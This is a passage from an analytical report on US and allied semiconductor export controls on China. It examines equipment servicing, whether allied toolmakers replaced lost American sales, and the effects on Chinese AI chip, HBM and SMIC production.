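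A World Bank analysis found that Japanese companies avoided the controls in that episode by moving production of the chemicals to their South Korean subsidiaries, where Japan's export rules did not apply. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands has a foreign direct product rule to cover such production. Moving production of chipmaking machines would be harder, because both countries also control the technology needed to make them. A Japanese company would need permission to send that technology abroad, though the simpler procedure for 42 countries and regions could make permission easier to get.

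The limits are political as well as legal. China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned that his country "won't just swallow" closer Dutch alignment with the United States. A licensing system lets a government refuse exports to a particular factory without announcing a policy against it. This may reduce the risk of retaliation, but it also makes the policy hard for Washington to verify.

### South Korea, Germany and Taiwan

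Germany and South Korea fill smaller but important parts of the market. Germany provides the optics and lasers in ASML's machines, and it has the same Article 9 power as the Netherlands. South Korea makes equipment for bonding and handling chips, as well as most of the world's HBM. It can restrict sales to named buyers, but its powers are narrower than those the US has under the Entity List. It has also used a law protecting industrial secrets to stop companies from transferring technology to China, even when it saw no link to weapons.

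Taiwan, which makes probe cards and handlers, comes closer than the others to the American approach. Some of its controls on advanced chips apply to China as a whole, and other laws restrict how Taiwanese citizens and companies can support the Chinese chip industry. These rules could matter for testing because a Chinese factory that has a tester still needs new probe cards for each chip design.

### What servicing involves, and what the allies allow

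Advanced chipmaking machines need constant upkeep. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' factories to calibrate machines, do preventive maintenance and replace parts, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. In a DUV machine, for example, an engineer has to replace the laser when it wears out. The replacement usually comes from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton of Japan.

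Japan and the Netherlands both let their companies service machines at factories known to make advanced-node chips. This includes machines that the companies could no longer sell there, ChinaTalk reports. The US companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA cannot service their machines at the same factories.

Export law affects some parts of the job more than others:

| What the engineer needs | Netherlands | Japan |
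|---|---|---|
| Labour by staff already in China | No general licence requirement | No general licence requirement |
| Specially designed parts for a listed machine | Licence | Licence |
| Software for using a listed machine | Licence | Licence |
| Technology needed to repair a listed machine | Licence | Apparently not covered by the 2023 additions |

Dutch and Japanese controls on repair know-how differ because the rules are worded differently. The Dutch rules cover technology for the "use" of a listed machine, which in EU export law includes maintenance and repair. Japan's 2023 additions cover technology for designing or making a machine, and software for using it. When the two countries extended their lists, the changes also affected machines that China had already bought. Until September 2024, for example, ASML could maintain its older immersion machines in China without a Dutch licence.

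It is unclear how often Japan and the Netherlands refuse the licences they require. CSIS says both countries have taken "often discreet" steps to limit sales and servicing at advanced Chinese factories, whereas ChinaTalk describes servicing as generally permitted. Both accounts could be right if officials let routine work continue but delay or refuse certain parts and upgrades. Neither government publishes enough about its decisions for outsiders to tell whether this is happening.

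A bill in the US Congress would push Japan and the Netherlands to end equipment servicing at certain Chinese factories. Dutch trade minister Sjoerdsma told parliament in November 2026 that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell (2026), *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). He had earlier explained that the bill could require a licence for maintenance at particular end users (Tweede Kamer (2026), *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*), which suggests that Dutch law does not require one now.

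The Dutch government could start restricting servicing under its existing rules by refusing licences for parts and software. Stopping engineers from doing the work would be much harder. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China and often use subcontractors, although ASML may send specialists from the Netherlands for difficult repairs. If the foreign companies left, Chinese factories could hire the local engineers directly.

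## Whether allied companies replace lost US sales

A Chinese factory that can no longer buy an etching machine from Lam Research may still be able to buy one from Tokyo Electron, because Japan restricts fewer buyers than the United States does. This is backfill, a sale that a foreign supplier makes because US rules stopped an American company from making it. China still gets the machine, and the American company loses revenue to a competitor.

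Allied sales to China can also rise for reasons other than replacing lost American sales. Chinese demand may be growing, or buyers may be stockpiling, which raises sales now and lowers them later. When ASML sells China a lithography machine, it takes no sale from an American company, because none makes a competing machine. A lost American sale may also go to a Chinese toolmaker such as Naura, in which case no ally gains and a matching allied ban would not prevent the sale. To establish backfill, a researcher has to show that an American company would have made the sale without the controls and that a foreign company made it instead.

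### A simple model

The effect of a ban depends on how much of the lost supply other companies replace:

machines denied = sales stopped × (1 − share replaced)

Suppose Chinese factories would buy 40 machines a year from American companies. If only the United States bans sales, and foreign rivals replace 90 per cent of those machines, the factories still get 36 and go without 4. American companies lose all 40 sales, or ten for each machine the factories go without.

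Now suppose that the suppliers of 85 of the 100 machines all stop selling. That share is realistic because the five largest toolmakers hold 80 to 85 per cent of the world market, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. If Chinese companies replace 20 per cent of the 85, they supply 17 extra machines and the factories go without 68.

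| Who stops selling | Sales stopped | Share replaced | Machines denied | Sales lost per machine denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States only | 40 | 90% | 4 | 10 |
| United States only | 40 | 50% | 20 | 2 |
| United States only | 40 | 10% | 36 | 1.1 |
| United States and allies | 85 | 20% | 68 | 1.25 |
| United States and allies | 85 | 50% | 42.5 | 2 |

An aligned ban is far more effective than a US-only ban if allies would otherwise replace most of the American machines. If they would replace only a tenth, a US-only ban would still deny China 36 machines, and alignment would add much less.

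The share of lost US sales that allied companies replace varies by type of machine and over time. 6do's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains that Dutch and Japanese companies had come to avoid markets that American companies dominated, because they might have spent billions on research only to win a small, unprofitable share. A US ban changes that calculation by leaving Chinese customers without a supplier. In the article's judgement, China would probably have needed decades to replace the American machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

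The model also treats all machines as interchangeable. If the four missing machines are the only ones that can inspect a critical layer, the factory may lose much more than 4 per cent of its output.

### Toolmakers' sales to China

China spent $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers in their 2024 fiscal years, 66 per cent more than in 2022, according to the Select Committee. The table combines the committee's totals with individual shares from Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) and dollar figures from McGuire. Amounts marked "about" are calculated from published shares and totals. The quarterly figures come from Applied Materials' results, including those in Asianet Newsable's *Why Applied Materials Stock Fell Over 4% After Hours Despite Q4 Beat*.

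| Period | Company | China revenue | Share of its revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | All five | about $23 billion | about 25% |
| Fiscal 2023 | Lam Research | about $4.4 billion | about 26% |
| Fiscal 2024 | All five | $38 billion | 39% |
| Fiscal 2024 | ASML | over $11.5 billion | 36% |
| Fiscal 2024 | Applied Materials | about $9.8 billion | 36% |
| Fiscal 2024 | Lam Research | about $6.3 billion | about 42% |
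| Fiscal 2024 | Tokyo Electron | over $5.5 billion | 44% |
| Fiscal 2024 | KLA | about $4 billion | about 40% |
| May–July 2025 | Applied Materials | $2.55 billion | 35% |
| August–October 2025 | Applied Materials | about $2.0 billion | 29% |
| May–July 2026 | Applied Materials | $2.51 billion | 28% |

The companies' fiscal years end in different months, so the 2024 figures do not all cover the same period. Still, they suggest that US controls had not shut American toolmakers out of China by then. Lam's China revenue rose by more than 40 per cent in a year.

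China's share of a company's revenue can fall because sales elsewhere grow. Figures from Applied Materials (2026) show that its China revenue fell by less than 2 per cent between the two May–July quarters, while revenue from the rest of the world rose by 39 per cent. If sales elsewhere had stayed flat, China's share would still have been about 35 per cent. The AI boom outside China therefore explains nearly all of the drop to 28 per cent.

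### What total sales can show

CSIS used company reports to compare revenue growth inside and outside China from 2016 to 2024. At the three big American toolmakers combined, revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year, both before and after the controls. China revenue also grew faster than other revenue at ASML and at the two Japanese companies, Tokyo Electron and Advantest. CSIS attributed this mainly to stockpiling.

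American and allied sales both grew. If allied companies had simply taken over the Americans' business, American sales should have fallen. But American companies might have sold still more without the controls, and CSIS's totals combine advanced and older machines. An American company could have lost every sale to one advanced factory and made up the revenue by selling simpler machines to ten others.

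American trade statistics are an even worse guide to lost sales, because they leave out machines that American companies ship from factories abroad. CSIS found that the three companies' equipment sales to China were 1.1 times US exports of such equipment to China in 2016, 1.6 times in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. Export figures alone would make it look as if the companies had lost business when they had moved some of their shipping to places such as Singapore and Malaysia. Industry sources told CSIS that much of this shift began as a legal way to avoid controls that applied only to goods leaving the United States.

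### Sales to restricted companies

The House Select Committee gathered more direct evidence by asking the five toolmakers how much they sold to particular Chinese customers. It counted a customer as "restricted" if it, or a known affiliate, was on any of three US government lists. Only the Entity List requires licences for exports. Of the other two, one identifies companies with military links and the other limits investment in some Chinese companies. The committee did not investigate whether any sale was illegal.

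In 2024 the three American toolmakers sold $786 million of equipment to companies that were already restricted when the sale took place. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. The American total had fallen by 56 per cent since 2022, while the combined total for the other two had more than tripled. (A footnote in the report says that American sales of this kind grew by 16 per cent, but they also fell from 3.4 to 1.5 per cent of the companies' worldwide revenue, which fits the 56 per cent fall much better.)

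Most of the increase in allied sales in the committee's count cannot have been backfill for lost American sales. The American companies' sales fell by about $1.0 billion, from $1.8 billion. If allied sales exactly tripled, they rose by $2.8 billion, from $1.4 billion to $4.2 billion. ASML made about 70 per cent of the allied sales in 2024, and its main product has no American competitor.

Growth in ASML and Tokyo Electron's total China revenue explains part of the increase in their sales to restricted companies. McGuire told Congress that these sales had tripled while the two firms' overall China revenue grew by only 50 per cent, but he misread the committee's figure. It was restricted companies' share of that revenue that grew by 50 per cent. If sales to restricted companies tripled and their share rose by half, total China revenue must have doubled. If restricted companies had kept their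 2022 share, sales to them would still have risen by about $1.4 billion, half of the actual $2.8 billion increase.

Some of the rise also comes from the committee's method, which leaves out sales made to a company before it was restricted. The United States added YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022. If Tokyo Electron had sold YMTC $500 million of machines both before and after that date, the committee would have recorded a $500 million increase in sales to restricted companies, although Tokyo Electron's sales had not changed. The method also understates what American companies lost, because the 2022 total leaves out their sales to YMTC before the listing.

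The committee's second measure avoids this problem by using the same group of buyers throughout, those restricted by February 2025. Applied Materials supplied its data on a different basis, so the table leaves it out.

| Share of worldwide revenue in 2024 | Lam and KLA | ASML and Tokyo Electron |
|---|---|---|
| From companies already restricted at the time of sale | 2% | 9% |
| From companies restricted by February 2025 | 20% | 19% |

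By this measure, American and allied suppliers depended almost equally on the same buyers. Unlike the allied suppliers, Lam and KLA made most of these sales before the buyers were listed. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies that were already restricted fell by about $900 million, while its sales to the wider group rose by $2 billion. The committee suspects that newer companies had taken over the work of the listed ones. In that case, Lam kept the business by selling to the newer Chinese companies.

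BIS also licensed some sales to listed companies, so a listing did not necessarily end all American sales to that buyer. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or had been returned without a decision.

Tokyo Electron is the allied company most likely to have replaced lost US sales, because it competes directly with all three American toolmakers. Its $1.23 billion in sales to restricted buyers that year is the most it could have replaced among those buyers, and the true amount was probably well below that, since some of them were already its customers. The figure excludes sales to advanced factories that were on none of the lists. CXMT, for example, was not on the Entity List, but American companies still could not freely supply its advanced production.

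Listings in December 2024 provided a better test. They added SwaySure, PST and SiEn, three chipmakers with links to Huawei that had been among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers. If allied companies quickly replace lost US sales, their sales to restricted buyers should have jumped in early 2025. Instead, ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to those buyers fell below their 2024 level, though they stayed above the 2022 level. These figures do not rule out later replacement, because they cover only a few months and the buyers may have been busy installing machines they already had.

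The committee probably has the records for a stronger test, which would compare one buyer's orders for one type of machine from Lam and Tokyo Electron before and after the listing. It has published only totals. These support its conclusion that allied companies kept selling where American companies could not, but they do not establish that allies replaced anything close to 90 per cent of the lost American sales.

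### What the industry says it has lost

Applied Materials told investors that US restrictions had closed about 10 per cent of the Chinese market to it in fiscal 2024 and more than double that in 2025, according to TrendForce. Its chief executive, Gary Dickerson, said foreign competitors could still supply customers that Applied could not. The figures do not show whether competitors took the orders Applied lost, or which ones did.

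Applied has also put a dollar value on some of its losses. In late 2025 new restrictions, apparently the short-lived Affiliates Rule, blocked $110 million of its shipments in one quarter. Parameter's *Applied Materials (AMAT) Stock Slides on China Demand Warning* reports that Washington then temporarily reversed the restrictions, so some of those sales may only have been delayed. It also gives an expected cost of $600 million for fiscal 2026. Kwon (2026), in *어플라이드, 4분기 매출 104억달러 '역대 최대'…전년比 53%↑*, put the company's eventual revenue for that year at $34.45 billion, so the expected cost would have been less than 2 per cent of revenue.

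Applied's record revenue suggests that demand elsewhere has made up for a good deal of what it lost to the controls, though it might have earned more without them. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors in 2024 that his company forecasts world demand for wafers and does not much mind which country makes them. KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, said in 2022 that customers who chose not to invest in China would move the investment elsewhere. If they are right, an American toolmaker can lose a Chinese sale to a Japanese rival and later gain one in Taiwan or the United States.

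Early forecasts of lost sales did not allow for how Chinese buyers would adapt. Rhodium Group's *Appendix Freeze in Place* (2022) assumed that American toolmakers would lose Chinese sales in proportion to the share of China's chipmaking capacity at 22 nanometres or finer. Rhodium chose 22 nanometres because a factory at that level would need a new kind of transistor to advance further, which could bring its equipment under the controls. This was a sensible way to estimate how much existing business was at risk, but Chinese companies then bought far more equipment for older chips. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models four scenarios for American chip companies, up to a complete break with China. Its results depend on how much trade each scenario removes, so they cannot show how much backfill has already occurred.

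CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that the controls have convinced Chinese buyers that American suppliers are unreliable, so they choose Chinese or third-country machines even when they could still buy American ones. There is some evidence for this. In 2019, before any significant US export controls applied to it, YMTC put more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, to work on removing American technology. Sales lost this way are a cost of the controls, but relaxing the rules might not bring them back.

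Many of the lost US sales go to Chinese companies, whose share of their home market grew by ten percentage points between 2024 and 2025, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Some of the business that American companies say they lost to foreign rivals may therefore have gone to Naura or AMEC.

### Why Dutch lithography sales surged

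The largest increase in allied sales was in lithography. China's share of the machines ASML sold worldwide, by number, doubled in two years:

| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

According to McGuire, China bought 90 immersion machines in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Counting machines overstates China's importance to ASML, because EUV machines cost much more and none went to China. By value, China accounted for 36 per cent of ASML's sales in 2024.

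AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) argues that SMIC, Huawei and others are acquiring older immersion machines and repurposing them for advanced chips. Chinese orders give this some support. After the Dutch government restricted ASML's newest immersion machines, Chinese orders for two of those models fell to zero, while orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. But the NXT:1980i is also useful for ordinary 28-nanometre production, so sales figures alone cannot show how buyers used it.

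Some of the toolmakers gave the Select Committee a more ordinary explanation, that customers outside China cut their spending in 2023 and this freed machines for Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022. This helps explain why sales of dry lithography machines also rose, even though few people worry about their use in advanced chips. The explanation fits 2023 better than 2024, when the backlog should have been shrinking.

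Stockpiling ahead of the September 2024 licence requirement for the NXT:1980i probably explains much of the second year's figure. China's share of ASML's revenue then fell to 24 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. One would expect a fall after early buying, although the new licence requirement may also have contributed.

None of these explanations involves allied lithography machines replacing American ones. The surge could even have helped American companies sell to China, since a factory that buys a lithography machine also needs machines for etching, deposition and inspection.

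### Advantest and Teradyne

Testers should be a good case for measuring how far allied companies replace lost US sales, because Advantest and Teradyne sell similar machines but only Teradyne needs a licence under the footnote 5 rule. Advantest also gained about ten percentage points of the world market for SoC testers in 2025, soon after that rule took effect.

The Chinese market is probably too small for backfill to explain most of that gain. Ten per cent of a $6.9 billion world market is $690 million, and Huafeng estimates that the whole mainland market was worth only $800 million to $1.2 billion in 2024. For backfill to account for the full gain, Advantest would have had to take between 58 and 86 per cent of that market from Teradyne in a single year. Even if the Chinese market doubled in 2025, Advantest would have had to take 29 to 43 per cent of it. The AI boom is a much more plausible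 explanation.

A fair comparison would exclude the effect of the AI boom by counting only the two companies' yearly sales of similar testers to mainland China. It would also separate sales to footnote 5 factories from sales to the ordinary test houses that both companies can supply. Customers are slow to change testers, so any replacement of lost US sales would take time to appear, and Teradyne might not win back a lost customer if the rules later changed.

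## What the controls have done to Chinese chipmaking

Equipment sales show which machines reached China, but Washington wanted to limit the AI chips that Chinese factories make with them. The controls could make those chips fewer, worse, later or more expensive, and could succeed at one of these while failing at another. The US goal of staying ahead of China is relative, so Chinese output could double without the policy failing if American output grew faster. But a government worried about a particular military use has to look at absolute numbers, because a few thousand chips may be enough for that use.

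### How many AI chips China makes

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, compared with 5.9 million AI chips from Nvidia. Based on peak arithmetic speed, Epoch estimates that Huawei's output will be equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce just under 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, or up to 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch's range.

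Epoch got its total by adding up the memory that Huawei could obtain.

| Chip | Source of memory | Ascends in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled before the US ban or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Only 16 per cent of these chips would use Chinese HBM. The smuggling figures have the weakest evidence behind them, because Epoch inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory. However, the total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips.

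Estimates for 2025 varied much more. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 Ascends, according to The Decoder. In *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025, McGuire used 400,000 as his central case. His deliberately aggressive case was 800,000, which is Epoch's best estimate. McGuire favours strict controls, but even in his aggressive case, Huawei made only about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, and that share would fall to 2 per cent in 2027.

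The 2025 total is a poor measure of what Chinese factories can make. Huawei had obtained about 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC by getting around US rules. Epoch counts roughly 300,000 single-die and 610,000 two-die Ascends for late 2024 and 2025. If a fifth of packages failed, those chips needed 1.9 million dies, all of which could have come from TSMC. Huawei also relied on stockpiled foreign HBM, which Epoch expects to run out in 2026. The 2027 total will therefore be the first to show what Chinese factories can make.

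Sources disagree about how many advanced wafers China can make. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that put output below 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity alone at 45,000 a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and called this estimate conservative. The difference between output and capacity would explain the gap only if more than half of SMIC's advanced lines were idle.

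The lower figure would still be enough for Huawei's processors. Large dies are more likely to contain a defect, and a common approximation is:

share of dies that work = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

Epoch assumes, for illustration, that 70 per cent of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone processor work, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre.

| Die | Area (mm²) | Share that work |
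|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 | 70% |
| One of two in an Ascend 950 | about 400 | 35% |
| One of two in an Ascend 910C | about 665 | 18% |
| Near the largest a lithography machine can print | 800 | 12% |

A wafer fits about 140 of the Ascend 950's dies, of which about 50 would work. If all 1.5 million Ascends were 950s, Huawei would need 3 million working dies, two per chip, or about 5,000 wafers a month. That is a quarter of Nikkei's figure, and it would be half if only 25 dies per wafer worked. Phone processors and other companies' AI chips compete for the same wafers, but SemiAnalysis also expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck for Ascends.

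Huawei's rivals add to China's total output of AI chips. Cambricon expected to make 142,000 in 2025 and wanted to make 500,000 in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. It may miss the 2026 target, since Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, reports that its latest sales fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened.

### Progress in high-bandwidth memory

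Memory is now the tightest constraint on Chinese AI chips. CXMT planned to start mass production of HBM3 in 2026 and finish developing the next generation, HBM3E, in 2027, according to DIGITIMES. But Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reports that CXMT had aimed to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026 and had yet to place orders for mass production.

CXMT then reached HBM3E earlier than planned. It began mass production in November 2026, according to a Morgan Stanley report cited by 장 (2026), in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*. Estimates of its yield, the share of its output that works, differ:

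| Source | CXMT's HBM3E yield |
|---|---|
| Reuters' sources, October 2026 | 20–30% |
| Nomura, December 2026 | about 25% after final test |
| Morgan Stanley, December 2026 | about 40% |

SK Hynix's yield is about 70 per cent. To make the same number of good stacks, CXMT would need 2.8 times as many wafers at a 25 per cent yield, or 1.75 times as many at 40 per cent. But low initial yields are normal. Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly began HBM3E production in 2024 at 10 to 20 per cent, and people in the Chinese industry expect CXMT to reach 50 to 70 per cent by the second quarter of 2027. CXMT's product is also slower than its name suggests. One of Reuters' sources said it performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

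ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* put the three leading memory makers more than two generations ahead of CXMT in late 2025 and said HBM3E would be "a tremendous achievement for China". CXMT was making HBM3E within about a year, at least in limited production. CXMT's supporters in the Chinese press now put the gap at about two years.

Forecasts of China's HBM output in 2026 differ mostly because of timing. AI Frontiers expected about 7 million stacks. Epoch estimated that 240,000 Ascends would use Chinese HBM, at four stacks each, which implies perhaps 1.2 million to 1.6 million stacks after allowing for memory that goes to other designers and packages that fail. Epoch assumes that CXMT reaches its forecast capacity only at the end of the year, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Without these assumptions, its estimate would have been four times as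 high, at 5 million to 6 million stacks. CXMT's late start favours Epoch's lower estimate.

CXMT's HBM capacity could grow quickly. SemiAnalysis, whose forecasts Epoch uses, expects it to rise from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Packaging may slow this growth, since CXMT has delayed a $2.4 billion HBM packaging plant in Shanghai from the middle of 2026 to the end of that year.

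On Epoch's central estimate, Chinese HBM alone would let Huawei make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, only 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Adding ten times as much smuggled HBM would raise that to 11 per cent. In Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, 18 times as many Chinese wafers would go into HBM as at the end of 2026, and Huawei would produce 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents. That is still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

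### Worse chips

The clearest physical evidence about SMIC comes from TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), which describes a teardown of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor. SMIC made the chip with a process called N+3, which packs transistors more densely than its earlier 7-nanometre processes but much less densely than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. A TechInsights analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware expected "significant yield challenges" because SMIC prints very fine wiring with repeated DUV exposures.

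Epoch puts the density of SMIC's N+3 process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half that of the TSMC process Nvidia uses for Rubin, its newest chip generation. Epoch expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20 per cent denser, so TSMC should keep its twofold lead until 2030.

The effect on AI chips is more than twofold. Nvidia's B300 can do 6.75 times as much low-precision arithmetic per second as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. McGuire pointed out that the 950 is less powerful than its predecessor, the 910C. One likely reason is that shrinking the dies from 665 to 400 square millimetres weakens the chip but doubles the share of dies that work, as the yield table shows.

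Huawei comes closer to Nvidia in memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, than in arithmetic. Huawei's 950DT reaches 4 terabytes a second, and Nvidia's B300 reaches 8. If the 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch assumes, and the B300 costs $40,000, a buyer gets the same bandwidth per dollar from either, but 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar from Nvidia. Bandwidth often limits how fast a model generates text, so Huawei's chips may be more competitive for running models than for training them. But half of the Ascend chips in Epoch's 2026 estimate are 950PRs, whose substitute for HBM delivers only 1.6 terabytes a second.

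Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its next large system connects 8,192 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72 chips. Messages between distant chips in Huawei's system have to share links, so its speed depends heavily on software that keeps most of the traffic local. That software is immature. According to Epoch, Huawei sent engineers to help the Chinese AI company DeepSeek train a model on Ascend chips, but even with their help DeepSeek could not complete a training run.

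### Later and more expensive chips

Epoch estimates that Huawei is three to four years behind Nvidia. The first Ascend chip to roughly match the peak performance of Nvidia's B200 will be the 970, due in late 2028, four years after the B200 arrived. But Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that the training version of the Ascend 960 will arrive three quarters early. McGuire had expected that chip at the end of 2027 and thought it would be Huawei's first to outperform Nvidia's H200, so Huawei may now reach that point in early 2027. Huawei admits, however, that it can't make enough chips to meet demand.

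Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to packaged chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. With a longer cycle, engineers also wait longer to find out whether a change has improved yield.

Costs have risen too. In September 2026 Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 per cent as memory became more expensive, according to Popa. Foreign HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. AI Frontiers puts memory at half the production cost of an AI chip, so if its price doubles, the chip costs 50 per cent more to make. The controls explain only part of the increase, because the AI boom has raised memory prices everywhere. State subsidies hide some of the cost of low yields from the companies that buy the chips.

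### Where the controls have had less effect

CXMT's ordinary memory business has grown greatly under the controls. Citrini Research, cited by TweakTown, projects that CXMT's capacity will reach 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 40,000 in 2020 and close to the American company Micron's 375,000. CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue doubled in a year to 10 per cent. Chipmakers can produce ordinary DRAM with older DUV machines, and CXMT could still buy many of those.

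Chinese toolmakers have grown too. By 2025 they had about a third of their home market, and domestic purchasing rules now favour them. According to CSIS, they supplied only 3.2 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment by value in 2023, almost all of it for older processes. Progress in advanced production is less evident. SMIC made the Kirin 9030 mainly with equipment it had bought before 2022, plus some domestic machines.

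Toolmakers also need somewhere to improve their machines. According to TrendForce, Chinese companies now test new equipment on a working production line at Fujian Jinhua, the memory start-up whose development a US listing effectively halted in 2018. Testing there can help Naura, AMEC and others find faults before they sell to CXMT or SMIC.

The same toolmakers are still vulnerable to export controls because they rely on foreign parts. Until October 2022 they could usually buy American components and hire American experts legally, and CSIS says losing both has made their work harder. Domestic purchasing rules count the nationality of the machine's seller, so the share of Chinese machines can rise without an equal fall in China's dependence on foreign components. If a Chinese etching machine needs an imported part, foreign governments could restrict that part instead of the whole machine.

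Chinese firms are also developing machines to assemble HBM. In March 2026, Naura showed a hybrid bonder, which joins dies by their copper contacts without solder. Tom's Hardware reports that other Chinese companies are designing assembly tools too. These products have to compete with foreign ones because China can still import most of this equipment.

### Did the controls slow China down?

The controls have almost certainly held back Chinese production of the most advanced processors. The measured density of SMIC's N+3 process fits well with a factory that must work without EUV lithography.

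It is much less certain how far ahead SMIC would be if it had been allowed to buy EUV machines. If it had received its first one in 2019, it might have begun using EUV only in the middle of the decade. TSMC was already using EUV commercially in 2019, but Intel did not use it in volume production until 2023, and SMIC had less experience than either. On that assumption, the refusal has set SMIC back a few years so far, and the delay will keep growing until China has its own machines.

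The evidence that the controls had an effect is weaker for memory and equipment, where Chinese firms were far behind before the controls began. A Bernstein analysis discussed by CSIS found that China was likely to beat its 2015 targets for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials. The difficulty of each technology predicted progress better than the strictness of the controls on it. CXMT's low HBM yields are also poor evidence, since its Korean rivals started with yields as low or lower without such restrictions.

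To estimate what would have happened without the controls, one would need to know which machines SMIC and CXMT would have bought, how quickly their engineers would have mastered them, and how much demand there would have been for the chips. Without controls on finished chips, Chinese companies would have bought more from Nvidia and probably less from Huawei, so China might have had much more computing power while making fewer AI chips of its own. The number of Ascend chips Huawei makes is therefore useful for judging the equipment controls but a poor measure of the whole policy's effect.

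### Did they speed up self-sufficiency?

China wanted to replace foreign chip equipment long before the United States tried to withhold it. A 2006 science plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology. A 2015 roadmap set targets for Chinese firms to supply half of the country's equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre processes before 2020, and 30 per cent for 20- to 14-nanometre processes before 2025. The state invested in AMEC in 2015 and gave Naura $1.3 billion in support in 2021, before the main controls.

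The controls did make the goal more urgent. CSIS dates the change to April 2018, when Washington cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American chips. Xi Jinping and other leaders treated this as a turning point, and the central government told local officials to "do everything in their power" for the chip industry. YMTC began its campaign to remove American technology the next year.

Greater effort did not immediately produce faster growth. CSIS collected research spending figures from the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers and found very rapid growth both before and after the controls, though it slowed somewhat after 2021. CSIS suggests that the companies were already expanding about as fast as they could and then lost foreign help in 2022. Stockpiling is another possible explanation for the slowdown, since a factory that rushes to buy foreign machines needs fewer Chinese ones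 for a while. The data leave out SMEE and Huawei's toolmaking affiliates, where some of the fastest growth may have occurred.

CSIS's figures also stop before the ten-point jump in Chinese firms' share of the domestic market in 2025. That jump supports the claim that the controls, or the fear of more of them, are now diverting orders to Chinese firms. But the end of stockpiling could also have raised their share by reducing total purchases. For example, if Chinese firms sold 25 machines in both years while total purchases fell from 100 to 71, their share would rise from 25 to 35 per cent. Naura's rising sales suggest that at least part of the increase was real growth.

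China succeeded in solar cells and electric cars without US export controls on those industries, so open trade would not necessarily have kept its chipmakers dependent on foreign tools. Tesla trained Chinese suppliers that now also serve its competitors, and more than 95 per cent of the parts in its Shanghai factory come from within China. Foreign toolmakers similarly taught Chinese chip factories to use their machines and sometimes developed processes for them under contract. The controls on advanced production ended much of that help. They have probably increased Chinese demand for domestic tools while making the best tools harder to develop. For advanced AI chips, the added difficulty has so far outweighed the extra demand, but for older chips the extra demand may already matter more.

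### Which controls had which effect

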